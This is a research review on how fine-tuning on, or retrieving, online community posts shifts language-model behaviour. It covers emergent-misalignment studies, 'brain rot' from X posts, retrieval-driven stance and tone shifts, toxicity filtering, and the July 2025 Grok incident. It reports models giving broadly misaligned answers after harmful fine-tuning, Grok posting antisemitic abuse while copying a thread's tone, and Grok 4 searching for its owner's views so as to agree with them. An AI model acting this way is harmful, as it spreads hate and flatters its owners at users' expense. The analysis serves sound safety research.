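Nadaf found a similar structure in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 before any harmful training. Nadaf gave the model identical answers after a prompt that described the speaker as either reckless or careful, and recorded how its internal activity differed. Blocking those differences throughout harmful fine-tuning cut broadly misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions changed nothing. However, blocking the differences also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data. The structure also may not come from pretraining, because the model was already a trained assistant.

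### Objections to the character account

If training simply strengthened an evil character, the misbehaviour should appear more or less everywhere. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that it depends on how close a question is to the training data. They took the activity h that each of 822 real user prompts produced in the model before harmful training, and the average activity c for the training prompts, and calculated the distance

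d = 1 − cos(h, c)

Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between this distance and the harmfulness of the answers after training averaged −0.73, so closer prompts tended to get more harmful answers. When the researchers instead told models to act evil without fine-tuning them, the average correlation was close to zero. They conclude that fine-tuning doesn't activate a general evil character. If this pattern also holds for human posts, a forum's norms should spread mainly to requests that resemble its threads and may barely affect other requests.

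The character can also be inconsistent. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained a Qwen model on six kinds of harmful data and found that some versions gave harmful answers but still described themselves as aligned.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) suggests that harmful training also damages a model's ability to keep its characters separate. Four models answered a moral questionnaire repeatedly while playing each of 100 people. After training on insecure code, a measure of how consistently a model answered as the same person fell by 75% on average. It fell by 60% even after training on secure code, so ordinary fine-tuning causes much of the drop. A model can only confine a forum's norms to the forum if it keeps its characters separate.

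A forum post, *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned*, proposes a simpler explanation, that the model loses its inhibitions and reverts toward plain text prediction. This resembles the loss of safety training that may explain Hawkins and colleagues' results on harmless data. But lost inhibitions can't fully explain emergent misalignment, because Wang and colleagues found just as much of it in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training.

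Harmless but odd text can have a similar effect. For *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?*, an amateur researcher had Claude Sonnet 4 write a small training set of harmless answers with a scatological theme. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for stronger evidence in this field, reports that training Llama 3.1 8B on data of this kind also produced emergent misalignment. Swearing may also be enough. In *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code*, a model trained on profanity misbehaved, but in a different way from the insecure-code models. A forum's log is odd text by a chatbot's standards and often contains swearing, so training on it might have this effect whatever the forum's norms are.

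### Do human-written documents have the same effect?

As far as Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) knew, fine-tuning had caused emergent misalignment only with text written by language models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, they therefore tested human writing, choosing the pages that seemed most likely to cause misalignment.

To find those pages, they first produced the effect in the usual way, by training four chat models, with 7 to 27 billion parameters, on 5,400 pieces of subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models answered eight unrelated questions 30 times each. Between 17% and 35% of the answers were misaligned, compared with less than 0.5% of those from copies trained on sound advice about the same subjects. In the models trained on harmful advice, features linked to sarcasm, manipulation, role play and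 attempts to get round a chatbot's restrictions were more active, while those linked to refusals and the assistant's identity were less active.

The researchers strengthened 126 of the suspicious features one at a time in well-behaved models. About a fifth of them produced misaligned answers, and the strongest did so 62% of the time, whereas random features almost never did. The researchers then searched a million web pages for the ones that most activated the features that had produced misaligned answers. The pages came from the Common Crawl part of Olmo 3's data, because the four models' own training data isn't public. Many of the top pages were fan-site descriptions of villains, accounts of abuse, or sarcastic blog and opinion posts about politics.

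For three of the features, the researchers selected 1,000 of these pages and made two main training sets. In the human-written set, GPT-4o-mini removed web clutter but kept each author's content and tone, and another model supplied a user's question for the page to answer. In the synthetic set, GPT-4o-mini used each page only as the starting point for a new question and answer. These are the results for the two Gemma models at the highest learning rate, at which each training step changes the weights most:

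| Training set | Gemma 2 9B, misaligned | Gemma 2 9B, incoherent | Gemma 3 27B, misaligned | Gemma 3 27B, incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written pages | 2.3% | 73.3% | 4.6% | 32.1% |
| Synthetic pairs from the same pages | 6.3% | 16.3% | 10.4% | 9.6% |

Slower training on 500 of the human-written pages kept the Gemma models mostly coherent, but less than 1% of their answers were misaligned. When the researchers used the raw pages as answers to "Tell me about this", the models often produced something that looked like a web page. The synthetic pairs also caused misalignment in a different model from the one whose features had picked out the pages. At a slower learning rate, pairs based on the pages picked out by Gemma 3's features made 10.8% of Gemma 2's answers misaligned, while 5% were incoherent.

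The content of the pages also mattered. Synthetic question-and-answer pairs based on random web pages made 4.0% of Gemma 3's answers misaligned, compared with 10.4% for pairs based on the selected pages. For Gemma 2, the figures were 3.8% and 6.3%. So model-written pairs can have some effect whatever page they come from, but villains and sarcasm in the pages increase it.

The difference between human and synthetic text is less certain than it appears in the table, because incoherent answers can't count as misaligned. Among coherent answers, the misaligned share for Gemma 3 is 6.7% with human-written pages and 11.5% with synthetic pairs. For Gemma 2 the shares are 8.6% and 7.5%, so synthetic text no longer produces more misalignment, though few coherent answers remain in that case. The safest reading is that human-written pages don't reliably produce a coherent, misaligned assistant, but they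 may still push a model towards misalignment while damaging its ability to answer coherently. Training on the raw pages increased the activity of 21 of the 23 features that the researchers checked.

### Knowledge of others or the model's own conduct

Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach a character from pretraining to the role of assistant rather than create a new one. The Bayes example shows why the form of the text could determine whether this happens. Villains on fan sites often boast of their cruelty, so a web page on which one does so is unsurprising. Learning to predict that page improves the model's knowledge of villains, but nothing on the page suggests that the assistant is one. If the same attitude appears in an assistant's reply to someone who wants advice, however, the reply is evidence against the assistant being careful, because a careful assistant would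 be unlikely to write it.

An experimenter can turn a forum log into training text in two ways. The first is to keep the whole thread, with the forum's name and its members' usernames, so that each insult appears under the name of the member who wrote it. The second is to cut the thread into prompts and answers, so that an insult can become the assistant's reply, the role in which the model will later answer every user. The second method therefore seems more likely to change the model's default behaviour, even when the comments are the same.

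The experiment doesn't isolate this effect, however. The human-written pages also filled the assistant's turn after a user's question, yet they mostly failed. Unlike the synthetic answers, they weren't really replies and weren't written in a language model's style. Either difference could explain the result. Vetter and colleagues leave the question open and propose a test with human-written instruction data on the same subjects.

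Li and colleagues changed the form of the training data but kept its content, for example by turning bad medical advice into code that returned the same wrong verdicts. Such changes reduced the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. Both versions appeared as the assistant's replies, so the speaker's role can't explain the difference. Li and colleagues point instead to the closer similarity between requests for advice and the open-ended questions in the test. By that reasoning, an advice forum with callous members could affect a chatbot's ordinary answers more than a much ruder board whose threads don't resemble requests for help.

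### OpenAI's tests on human-written answers

Unlike most web pages, forum replies respond to somebody. Wang and colleagues tested something closer to this by fine-tuning GPT-4o on human-written answers. Their data included wrong solutions to mathematics problems, insecure code from public repositories, and general questions and answers that were broken or violated OpenAI's content policy. They also used good answers of each kind for comparison.

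After only five to ten training steps, some models gave a moderate or high share of misaligned answers, but their answers also became incoherent as misalignment rose. Among models that were at most slightly incoherent, misalignment was below 1% for every dataset. Bad data produced only slightly more misalignment than good data, and not consistently. The feature for morally dubious characters, which was active in every model with emergent misalignment, was only weakly active here.

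The team concluded that this was probably a different effect. The models produced garbled, edgy text, and some of it was coherent and nasty enough for the automatic judge to classify as misaligned. One model, trained on harmless Python functions, gave sensible advice about keeping a neighbour off the lawn and then suggested urinating on it to assert dominance.

The researchers suspect the cause is training on text the model would be unlikely to write itself. GPT-4o rewrote four of the datasets so lightly that many changes were hard to notice, and models trained on the rewritten versions were less incoherent and less misaligned. This may also help explain why Vetter and colleagues' synthetic pairs worked better than the human-written pages, since a model can learn from text close to its own style without losing coherence.

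The version of GPT-4o without safety training already gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, in a few narrow areas such as unprompted suggestions of suicide. Fine-tuning it on benign human data raised the rate to as much as three times that level, but the misaligned answers stayed mostly in the same areas.

OpenAI's results make it less likely that ordinary human posts cause emergent misalignment, but they don't rule it out. None of the datasets was a log of a hostile community, and Wang and colleagues say that more clearly malicious human text might still cause it. The proportion of bad text would probably matter too. In their synthetic experiments, misalignment appeared when about 25% of the health advice was wrong or 75% of the code was insecure, and many forums have a smaller share of hostile replies than that.

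Two existing models could help settle the question. In February 2026 the developer davidafrica released *davidafrica/qwen2.5-fourchan_s1098_lr1em05_r32_a64_e1* (2026), a chat version of Qwen2.5 7B further trained, judging by its name, on 4chan text. On the model's page, the developer warns that it was trained "bad on purpose" but doesn't describe the data, give test results or name a paper. A companion model, *davidafrica/qwen2.5-incel_slang_s669_lr1em05_r32_a64_e1* (2026), was apparently trained with the same settings on the slang of incels, an online subculture of men who resent their lack of sexual partners. Comparing the two with a third copy trained on a polite forum would directly test whether a community's text changes answers on unrelated subjects.

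### "Brain rot" from posts on X

Another experiment found large changes after training on human posts. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) asked whether trivial social media content harms language models. They built training sets from a million public posts on X, using two definitions of junk.

The first definition was based on engagement. Junk posts were shorter than 30 tokens and had more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes in total, while control posts were longer than 100 tokens and had none. The second was based on quality. GPT-4o-mini separated sensational or superficial posts from thoughtful ones, and its labels matched those of human judges 76% of the time. Each junk set and its control had about 1.22 million tokens. The researchers continued the pretraining of four chat models on these posts, then trained each one on 5,000 examples of ordinary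 instructions and answers so it could still follow requests.

They measured personality with TRAIT, a multiple-choice test that asks what the model would do in particular situations. These are the psychopathy scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, under the engagement definition:

| Model | Before the posts | After control posts | After junk posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2.2 | 39.7 | 75.7 |
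| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 9.5 | 4.4 | 12.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 21.5 | 0.8 | 2.1 |

Llama 3's score rose from 2.2 to 75.7 after training on junk posts, but just over half of that rise also appeared after training on the control posts. The other models' scores either hardly changed or fell, with Qwen3's dropping by about 19 points after training on junk. Junk produced a higher score than the control in all four models, but for the three Qwen models the differences were between 0.8 and 7.8 points. Under the quality definition, the differences were between 0 and 0.6 points for the Qwen models and about 20 for Llama 3.

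Llama 3's psychopathy score changed erratically, rather than rising steadily, as the share of junk posts in the training mixture increased. Under the engagement definition, it was 39.7 with no junk, 39.3 with 20%, 29.4 with 50%, 74.1 with 80% and 75.7 with only junk. Under the quality definition, the corresponding scores were 25.8, 27.3, 23.5, 9.3 and 46.1, so the model trained on 80% junk scored much lower than the control. Swings this large suggest that the score is unstable after training, which adds to the usual doubts about questionnaires.

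The evidence for lost ability is better. Under the engagement definition, Llama 3's accuracy on school science questions, when it reasoned before answering, fell steadily from 72.1% with no junk to 57.2% with only junk. The researchers also trained Llama 3 on general web pages and on a random sample of posts from X:

| Llama 3 8B after training on | Science questions | Finding information in long texts | Risk score on harmful requests |
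|---|---|---|---|
| No posts | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |
| Long posts with no engagement | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
| General web pages | 66.6 | 90.3 | 75.2 |
| Random posts from X | 66.8 | 76.4 | 83.1 |
| Short, popular posts | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |

Higher is better in the first two columns and worse in the last. Short, popular posts did the most damage on every measure. But random posts caused about half the loss on science questions that short, popular posts did, and nearly 80% of the rise in risk. General web pages caused half of the rise in risk, probably because the model lost some of its safety training. Xing and colleagues don't report personality scores for these two controls, so it isn't clear how much random posts or web pages would raise Llama 3's psychopathy score.

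After junk training, the model lost accuracy mainly because it answered without reasoning first, which accounted for about three quarters of its wrong answers on science questions. Short posts alone don't explain this, because a model trained on short posts regardless of their popularity answered without reasoning in only 30% of its errors. The model may have picked up a habit from popular posts, giving a quick verdict without showing any reasoning, and applied it to subjects the posts never covered. If so, this is closer to importing a manner of writing than a set of values.

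It's hard to call it a community's norm, though, because the junk posts came from all over X and had little in common except their length and popularity. The people who wrote them may not have shared any expectations about how to behave. The control was also unusual, because 14% of its posts were exact duplicates, which suggests a lot of spam.

Hostility in the posts doesn't explain the results well either. On a scale from 0 to 1, a toxicity classifier scored junk posts at an average of 0.052 under the engagement definition and 0.054 under the quality definition. The toxicity gap between junk and control posts was larger under the quality definition, yet its effects on the models were weaker. Engagement junk contained more anger and negative sentiment than its control, which Xing and colleagues consider a possible influence on the personality scores.

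### Attempts at repair

Xing and colleagues tried several ways to repair the Llama 3 model trained only on short, popular posts. First they had it criticise and revise its own answers. It skipped its reasoning less often but made more errors overall, because its criticisms were poor. When GPT-4o-mini supplied the criticism instead, six rounds brought the rate of skipped reasoning close to the original model's. This suggests the model had kept some of its ability to reason, although GPT-4o-mini's corrections also helped it with facts and logic.

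Further training only partly repaired the models. The team tried between 5,000 and 50,000 instruction examples, the largest set having 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk. They also tried up to 2.4 million tokens of general web pages and up to 1.2 million tokens of the control posts. Instruction examples worked best, but the best repaired models still scored worse than the original, by 17.3 points on science questions, 9 on long texts and 17.4 on risk.

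Emergent misalignment was much easier to reverse in OpenAI's experiments. After 35 small training steps on secure code, the insecure-code version of GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 0.1% of the time. Training on correct health advice instead reduced the rate to 0.5%. The two studies used different models and measured different things, so the comparison is rough. But a character that fine-tuning has recently strengthened may be easy to weaken again because the model can still behave like the careful assistant, whereas it may have to relearn a damaged skill.

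## Does retrieving a community's posts have the same effect as training on them?

Training on posts can do damage that is hard to repair, as it did to Llama 3. Retrieval can't harm a model in this way because it leaves the weights alone. If x is the user's question, R the retrieved posts and θ the weights, the model draws its answer y from the distribution

p(y | x, R, θ)

Training on a forum's posts changes the model's weights, which are used to produce every answer. Retrieval only adds posts to the prompt, so once they are removed, the model assigns the same probabilities to answers to a given question as it did before.

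While the posts are in the prompt, they can have a large effect, because they are clues to what kind of text comes next. In the earlier example, a tenth of the training replies came from a forum where 20% were hostile and the rest from places where 2% were, so a base model with no clue to the source would expect hostility 3.8% of the time. One hostile post in the prompt raises the probability that the text comes from the forum from 10% to

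(0.1 × 0.20) / (0.1 × 0.20 + 0.9 × 0.02) = 53%

and the probability that the next reply is hostile to about 11%. After three hostile posts, the forum is 99% likely and the chance of a hostile reply is close to 20%. The model hasn't learned anything from these posts. They bring out a way of writing that it picked up in training, so retrieval can depend on what earlier training taught. A chat model should react less strongly, since its developers have trained it to answer in an assistant's voice whatever the prompt contains.

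The effect of retrieved posts can outlast the posts themselves if the model's replies remain in its context. A hostile reply stays in the conversation after the software drops the posts that provoked it, and some assistants save notes on a conversation and load them into later ones. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) has a good design for studying this. Language models hold Reddit-style discussions that start from real r/politics posts, all rated non-toxic by a classifier. Each discussion runs twice with the same random seed, once with a toxic prompt for one participant and once with a neutral prompt, so any difference between the two runs must start with that participant. The researchers then alter the shared transcript in 200 pairs of discussions and the participants' memory in another 200, which can show how toxicity spreads after the original prompt has taken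 effect.

### Posts as evidence

An assistant can use a retrieved post as evidence for its answer or as an example of how to write one. Suppose someone asks whether to buy a certain share, and the software finds ten posts from r/wallstreetbets. If the assistant uses them as evidence, it might report that members expect the price to rise, or even recommend the share. If it uses them as examples, it might copy their tone and call the user an idiot. The instructions probably matter a good deal, and so does the layout, since the assistant is more likely to summarise posts shown as a list of search results and to add a reply to posts shown as a thread.

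In *MillStone*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) measured how far evidence can move a model's stance. They took 107 disputed questions from Encyclopaedia Britannica's ProCon website and about a thousand human-written arguments for one side or the other. The models had to choose a side after reading a prompt that contained no arguments, arguments for one side only, three for one side and one for the other, or equal numbers for both. Five models answered all the questions and four more answered the ten on which the first five disagreed most, with 90 answers from each model for every set of arguments.

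Claude 3.5 Haiku was evenly split on whether to take down historic statues. When given only arguments in favour, it supported removal every time, and when given only arguments against, it opposed removal 97.2% of the time. Llama 3.1 405B always gave a negative opinion of the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law, after reading only criticism of it. With one favourable argument among the critical ones, it gave a negative opinion 6.7% of the time.

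These examples are extreme cases. In 39% of the combinations of model and question, the model already gave the same answer at least 95% of the time without any arguments, and each of the five fully tested models was unmoved by one-sided arguments on some questions. Llama 3.1 8B became 12.2 points more favourable to a ban on TikTok after reading arguments against one. The researchers' overall score for openness to arguments was only 5.2 to 7.1 out of 100 for those five models. But that score gives one-sided arguments the least weight and doesn't count shifts that leave the model's majority answer unchanged, so neither it nor the examples show how large the effect typically is.

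Retrieved text can also make a model more willing to take a position, even when the text favours neither side. With no arguments in the prompt, Claude Opus 4 refused to take a position on gun control 83.3% of the time. It never refused when the prompt contained arguments, even when there were equal numbers for each side.

The experiment's arguments came from a reference site and cited their sources, which most forum posts don't, so a community's posts might be less persuasive. The models also had to pick one of two positions, whereas an assistant answering a real user can describe both. One-sided evidence can therefore reverse a model's stance, but a handful of Reddit comments would probably do so less often than the arguments in the experiment did.

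### When the search finds several sides

Retrieving text from opposing sides doesn't filter out their slants. In *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?* (RAG is retrieval-augmented generation, and QA is question answering), Lai, Zou and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,907 questions about news events and paired each with three articles, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. GPT-4o-mini answered each question from one article at a time, and the researchers split the answers into about 71,400 separate facts. They classified about 5,200 of these as slanted, meaning that only one side's answer included the fact and that including it could sway readers, even if it was true.

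Next they gave models all three articles at once. For each side k, they calculated

SBias(k) = (slanted facts from side k that appear in the answer) / (all slanted facts from side k)

and they calculated the same kind of share for the remaining, unslanted facts. These are the results for two families of models on a sample of 500 questions:

| Share of facts that reached the answer | Unslanted | Slanted, left | Slanted, centre | Slanted, right |
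|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36% | 41% | 47% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 38% | 46% | 51% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39% | 46% | 53% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 37% | 54% | 66% | 62% |

The models repeated roughly half of the slanted facts from every side. The larger model in each family repeated more of them, though each of these figures has a margin of error of five or six points. All eight models tested on this sample also repeated a larger share of the slanted facts than of the unslanted ones. This comparison is rough because the two shares are averages over slightly different sets of questions, but the models certainly weren't screening out the slant. A short instruction to stay neutral didn't reliably help.

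The evidence is weak for Lai and colleagues' description of the models as favouring some sides over others. On the full set of questions, four models repeated right-leaning slanted facts more often than centrist ones, but only by 0.9 to 3.1 points, and none of the four differences was statistically distinguishable from zero. Several newer models repeated centrist slanted facts most often. The labels are also uncertain, since the five people who judged a sample of the facts agreed only moderately about which were slanted.

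If a model passes on about half of the slant in what it retrieves, the choice of sources largely determines the slant of its answer. A search that covers only one forum would give the model that forum's selection of facts, with no other sources to balance it.

### Posts as examples of how to write

*Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025) provides the clearest evidence that models copy the tone of posts in the prompt. In the study, language models played particular users of X. Every model wrote few toxic replies when the prompt included none of the user's past tweets. When the prompt included past tweets and some were toxic, even models that don't usually write toxic replies produced some.

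The researchers also compared each reply's toxicity with the range in the user's own tweets. The larger models often wrote replies more toxic than the tweets they had seen. Replies from Google's Gemini models, particularly the smaller one, were mostly about as toxic as the user's most toxic tweets. A model that matched the frequencies in the sample would have been mild most of the time, as most users were. These models seem to have treated the nastiness of a few tweets as the user's defining trait. But the models were imitating a person, and an assistant that finds the same tweets while looking something up may not copy them at all.

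Jain and colleagues also gave a model people's past comments, taken from r/science, a heavily moderated subreddit. Their study appeared in August 2026 but used Gemini 1.0 Pro, a model from 2023. The prompt contained a post, the thread beneath it and earlier comments by one user, and the model had to write that user's next comment. In a second version, it also saw the replies that came after the missing comment. The model did well on form. About 90% of the time, its comment matched the real one on whether it was a statement or a question, though it wrote more formally than the users did. It did worse on emotion, matching the real comment on anger only 54% of the time in both versions.

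Jain and colleagues' statistics appear to show that the model's imitations of Reddit users were more joyful and less angry than the real comments, although the researchers conclude the opposite. They define each difference as the real comment's score minus the model's, and the test statistic is negative for joy (−29.8) and positive for anger (43.0). They interpret their formality results according to this definition, so the mistake is probably in their conclusion about emotions. The study therefore isn't good evidence that models imitate Reddit users too angrily. It also doesn't show what the comment histories contributed, because the model never did the task without them.

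### Is the community's name enough?

Retrieval would add little if a subreddit's name were enough for a model to write like its members. Wen, Lim and Ma (2026) tested this in *Handle with CARE*. They collected 2,194 posts from 2020 that linked to news articles about COVID-19, in 207 subreddits, and took up to five of the most upvoted direct replies to each post, for a total of 9,947 comments. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview then wrote one comment on each article under three conditions. The prompt contained only the article, the article and the subreddit's name, or both plus the subreddit's description of itself and an instruction to reason step by step about the community's values.

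GPT-5 labelled the tone of the real and generated comments. The researchers sorted its 362 descriptions, such as "sarcastic" or "resentful", into 141 groups of synonyms. They counted a generated comment as a match if its tone was in the same group as that of any real comment on the same post. They also checked whether the overall attitude to the news was positive, negative or neutral.

| | Attitude matches | Tone matches | Sarcastic comments |
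|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, article only | 63% | 41% | 37.9% |
| – with the subreddit's name | 62% | 40% | 30.7% |
| – with name, description and reasoning | 60% | 37% | 22.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, article only | 59% | 36% | 36.5% |
| – with the subreddit's name | 63% | 42% | 29.4% |
| – with name, description and reasoning | 62% | 38% | 23.4% |
| Real comments | – | – | 23.4% |

With the description and reasoning, both models used about the right amount of sarcasm, but they did not get better at predicting which news would provoke it, since the share of tone matches fell. They also predicted negative reactions to news that members had received well or neutrally. Knowing the community did bring the models' average attitude and mix of tones in each subreddit closer to the members', especially for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models could roughly match a community's usual manner but couldn't predict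 its reaction to a given event.

The effect varied between subreddits. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, adding the subreddit's name improved the tone match for 79 subreddits and worsened it for 85. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, it improved the match for 95 and worsened it for 75. Wen and colleagues see a fairness problem, because some communities gain while others lose. But each subreddit supplied only about 11 posts, so one or two comments could change its result. If every subreddit that changed were equally likely to improve or get worse, a split at least as uneven as 95 to 75 would occur about one time in seven. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, adding the name, description and reasoning to the article-only condition improved the match for 71 subreddits and worsened it for 103, which is harder to explain by chance.

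The prompts named the community but included none of its posts, so the study measures only the effect of the name, which depends on what the model learned in earlier training. Recent posts might help more because they could show what members were angry about that week. In the r/AmItheAsshole experiments, naming the forum also did little, but listing the values that members cite brought the model's judgements much closer to theirs.

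### Grok in July 2025

Grok, xAI's chatbot, replies to people who tag it on X, and its prompt can include the other posts in the thread. At about 11 pm Pacific time on July 7, 2025, xAI changed Grok's code and accidentally restored some old instructions. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that the change was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot.

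During those hours, Grok posted antisemitic abuse. In the best-known exchange, described in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025), a troll account under the name Cindy Steinberg called children who died in a flood at a Christian summer camp in Texas "future fascists". Grok replied that people with surnames like Steinberg kept turning up in anti-white activism, and used a catchphrase from an antisemitic meme. When a user asked which 20th-century figure would deal with the problem best, Grok named Adolf Hitler, and when another asked why, it recommended camps. It also called itself "MechaHitler". By about 6 pm Eastern time on July 8, it was posting that it condemned Nazism.

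xAI apologised on the night of July 11 and blamed three of the restored instructions, which the software developer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog. One described Grok as blunt and unafraid to offend politically correct people. Another read "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response." The third asked for engaging replies, written as a human would write them. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put engaging the user above its core values, and to follow the tone of earlier posts in the thread, including hate speech, when it should have answered responsibly or refused. xAI said that the underlying language model was not the cause, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports.

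On this account, the second instruction turned the posts in a thread into examples to copy. Under the replacement instructions, posts were more like evidence, because Grok was supposed to search for sources on all sides of a controversial question and assume that opinions from the media and X users were biased.

### Was the thread to blame?

The main objection to xAI's explanation is that, as Engadget reported, Grok sometimes made Nazi references without prompting. The historian Angus Johnston, cited by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, also disputed the idea that users had simply manipulated the bot. The Steinberg exchange partly supports this objection. The troll's post was cruel but not antisemitic, so Grok can't have copied the meme from it. The meme must have come from Grok's training, from other posts in the thread or from a search. CBS News reported that Grok seemed to be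 taking information from far-right troll accounts. Grok had misidentified the person behind the Steinberg account, and it kept making antisemitic comments after admitting the error, sometimes in the same conversation.

An instruction in the prompt could still have made Grok raise a subject that neither the user nor the thread had mentioned. Two months earlier, after someone at xAI made an unauthorised change to its prompt, Grok had answered a question about a baseball player's pay by discussing "white genocide" in South Africa.

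Others suspected the model's training. In Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, Solomon Messing, a researcher at New York University, said a change in training was a likelier cause than a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to a chatbot). But Messing spoke before xAI had named the three restored lines. Messing was judging a different instruction, about politically incorrect claims, which xAI had published and then deleted. Futurism cites a person who had worked closely with Grok models. This person thought the underlying model probably had no Nazi tendencies, but that the version released on X lacked some controls that developers usually add after pretraining. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, also cast doubt on the company's explanation. In a July 12 post that Maginative (2025) reproduces, Musk wrote that he had spent hours on the system prompt without solving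 the problem, because there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level".

These explanations can all be partly true. A model instructed to match a thread's tone can only produce fluent antisemitism if it has learned how antisemites write, and missing controls would make such text easier to elicit.

The case suggests that hostile posts weren't enough on their own, since X had plenty of them before July 7 and Grok could already read them. But the case doesn't show how much the posts added to the effect of the instructions, because an instruction to be blunt and unafraid of causing offence could produce some abuse even in a polite thread. Separating the two effects would require running the old and new instructions on both hostile and polite threads. xAI said it had identified the three lines by experiment, but its explanation gave no figures. The end of the episode doesn't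 separate the effects either, because xAI also began to block hate speech before Grok posted it, and replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4 on July 9.

A smaller fault in Grok 4 is better evidence about retrieval. Willison quotes xAI's explanation that, when users asked for its surname, Grok 4 didn't have one, so it searched the internet, found the viral posts about "MechaHitler" and answered with that name. When users asked what it thought about a topic, it searched for what xAI or Musk had said, so as to agree with them. In both cases the model used what it found as evidence about itself, without being instructed to copy anyone's tone. xAI responded by instructing Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity. The surname fault also shows that a prompt's effect can outlast the prompt, since Grok's posts of July 8 had become material for later searches.

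### Retrieval and fine-tuning on the same posts

No controlled experiment appears to have measured toxicity or stance both when a model retrieves a community's posts and when it is fine-tuned on them. Pagan and colleagues come closest, since they used both methods to imitate social media users. Retrieval more reliably made the models' replies harder to tell from human ones than fine-tuning did. The researchers suggest that models mostly lack specific cues about style and context, which examples and retrieved posts can supply better than fine-tuning.

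But the researchers added fine-tuning last, with the retrieved posts still in the prompt, so the results don't show what fine-tuning does by itself. The prompt may already have contained much of what fine-tuning could have taught. And retrieval could have looked less useful if they had fine-tuned the models first. Being hard to detect is also a poor measure of how well a model follows a community's norms.

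A direct comparison would need one set of posts and four versions of a model: untouched, with retrieval, with fine-tuning, and with both. Posts from another forum on the same subject could serve as the control for each method. Every version would answer questions that trigger retrieval of the forum's posts and questions that don't. When no posts are retrieved, the retrieval version must behave like the untouched model, so only fine-tuning could change the model's default behaviour.

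How often a community's posts are retrieved depends on the search software. A request for a cover letter is unlikely to bring up posts from r/wallstreetbets, but a question about a pension might, even if the user has never heard of the forum. With retrieval, a community's influence extends to whatever subjects the search links to its posts, and developers can inspect or limit those links. After fine-tuning, developers have to test the model to find out which subjects the influence reaches.

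## Can filtering or labelling the logs keep unwanted norms out?

Testing a model after training is slow, so developers often try to deal with unwanted norms by changing the logs before training. They can delete the offending text, or keep it and label it so that the model learns to write that way only when given the label.

### How well toxicity filters work

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, pretrained 28 small models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, to measure the effects of choices like these. They tested filtering on C4, a cleaned set of web pages from Common Crawl. They used Perspective to score each page's toxicity from 0 to 1, then deleted every page above a threshold. A cruder filter deleted any page that contained a word from a public list of obscenities, and a reverse filter deleted the least toxic pages.

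They then scored what each model wrote in response to provocative prompts. They also fine-tuned each model to recognise toxic language and tested it on four datasets. The changes are relative to a model trained on all of C4:

| Pages deleted | Text kept | Toxic output | Recognition of toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score above 0.9 | 94.9% | −9.0% | −0.9% |
| Score above 0.7 | 85.8% | −23.8% | −1.6% |
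| Score above 0.5 | 75.8% | −35.0% | −1.8% |
| Score above 0.3 | 60.8% | −52.1% | −5.2% |
| Any listed word | 78.6% | −25.6% | −1.8% |
| Score below 0.06 (reverse filter) | 92.2% | +15.6% | +1.4% |

The strictest filter halved toxic output but deleted two fifths of the text. Filtering also made the model worse at recognising hate speech, mostly on two deliberately difficult test sets, where scores fell from 89.0 to 82.1 and from 84.2 to 75.6. On the other two sets, they fell by less than two points. A model trained on little abusive text is therefore worse at detecting the subtler kinds of abuse, even after further training for that task.

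The strictest filter also lowered scores on general question answering by 2.7% on average. The reverse filter raised them by 1.7% even though it also removed text, so the drop may not be due simply to having less text.

The word list deleted 50% more text than the 0.7 threshold did, for almost the same reduction in toxic output. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, had already found that toxicity doesn't depend much on particular words. They gave GPT-2 the openings of sentences from web pages and sampled 25 continuations of each. When the opening was harmless, there was a 48% chance that at least one continuation was toxic. Preventing the model from writing any word on the same list reduced this only to 43%. Continuing its pretraining on non-toxic documents reduced it to 23%, and continuing on toxic ones raised it to 77%.

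Dropping whole sources is harder to get right, because it isn't always obvious which ones are toxic. When Longpre and colleagues removed the chat and social sources from the Pile, another public collection, toxic output rose by 0.4%. Those sources made up only 1.2% of the text and included technical-support chat, old company emails and film subtitles, so the result doesn't show what removing a hostile forum would do. Removing books, the most toxic source, cut toxic output by 6.2%. Filtering for quality can also increase toxic output. Keeping only the C4 pages that most resembled sources such as Wikipedia and books raised it by 7% to 11%.

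### What filters miss and what they wrongly delete

A toxicity filter screens for abusive language, so it will pass a polite post arguing that women shouldn't vote. Feng and colleagues filtered hateful posts out of their partisan text, but the remaining text still moved their models to the left or right. To remove opinions as well, a developer would need a stance classifier and would have to decide which opinions are unacceptable, a choice that is much harder to defend than a rule against insults.

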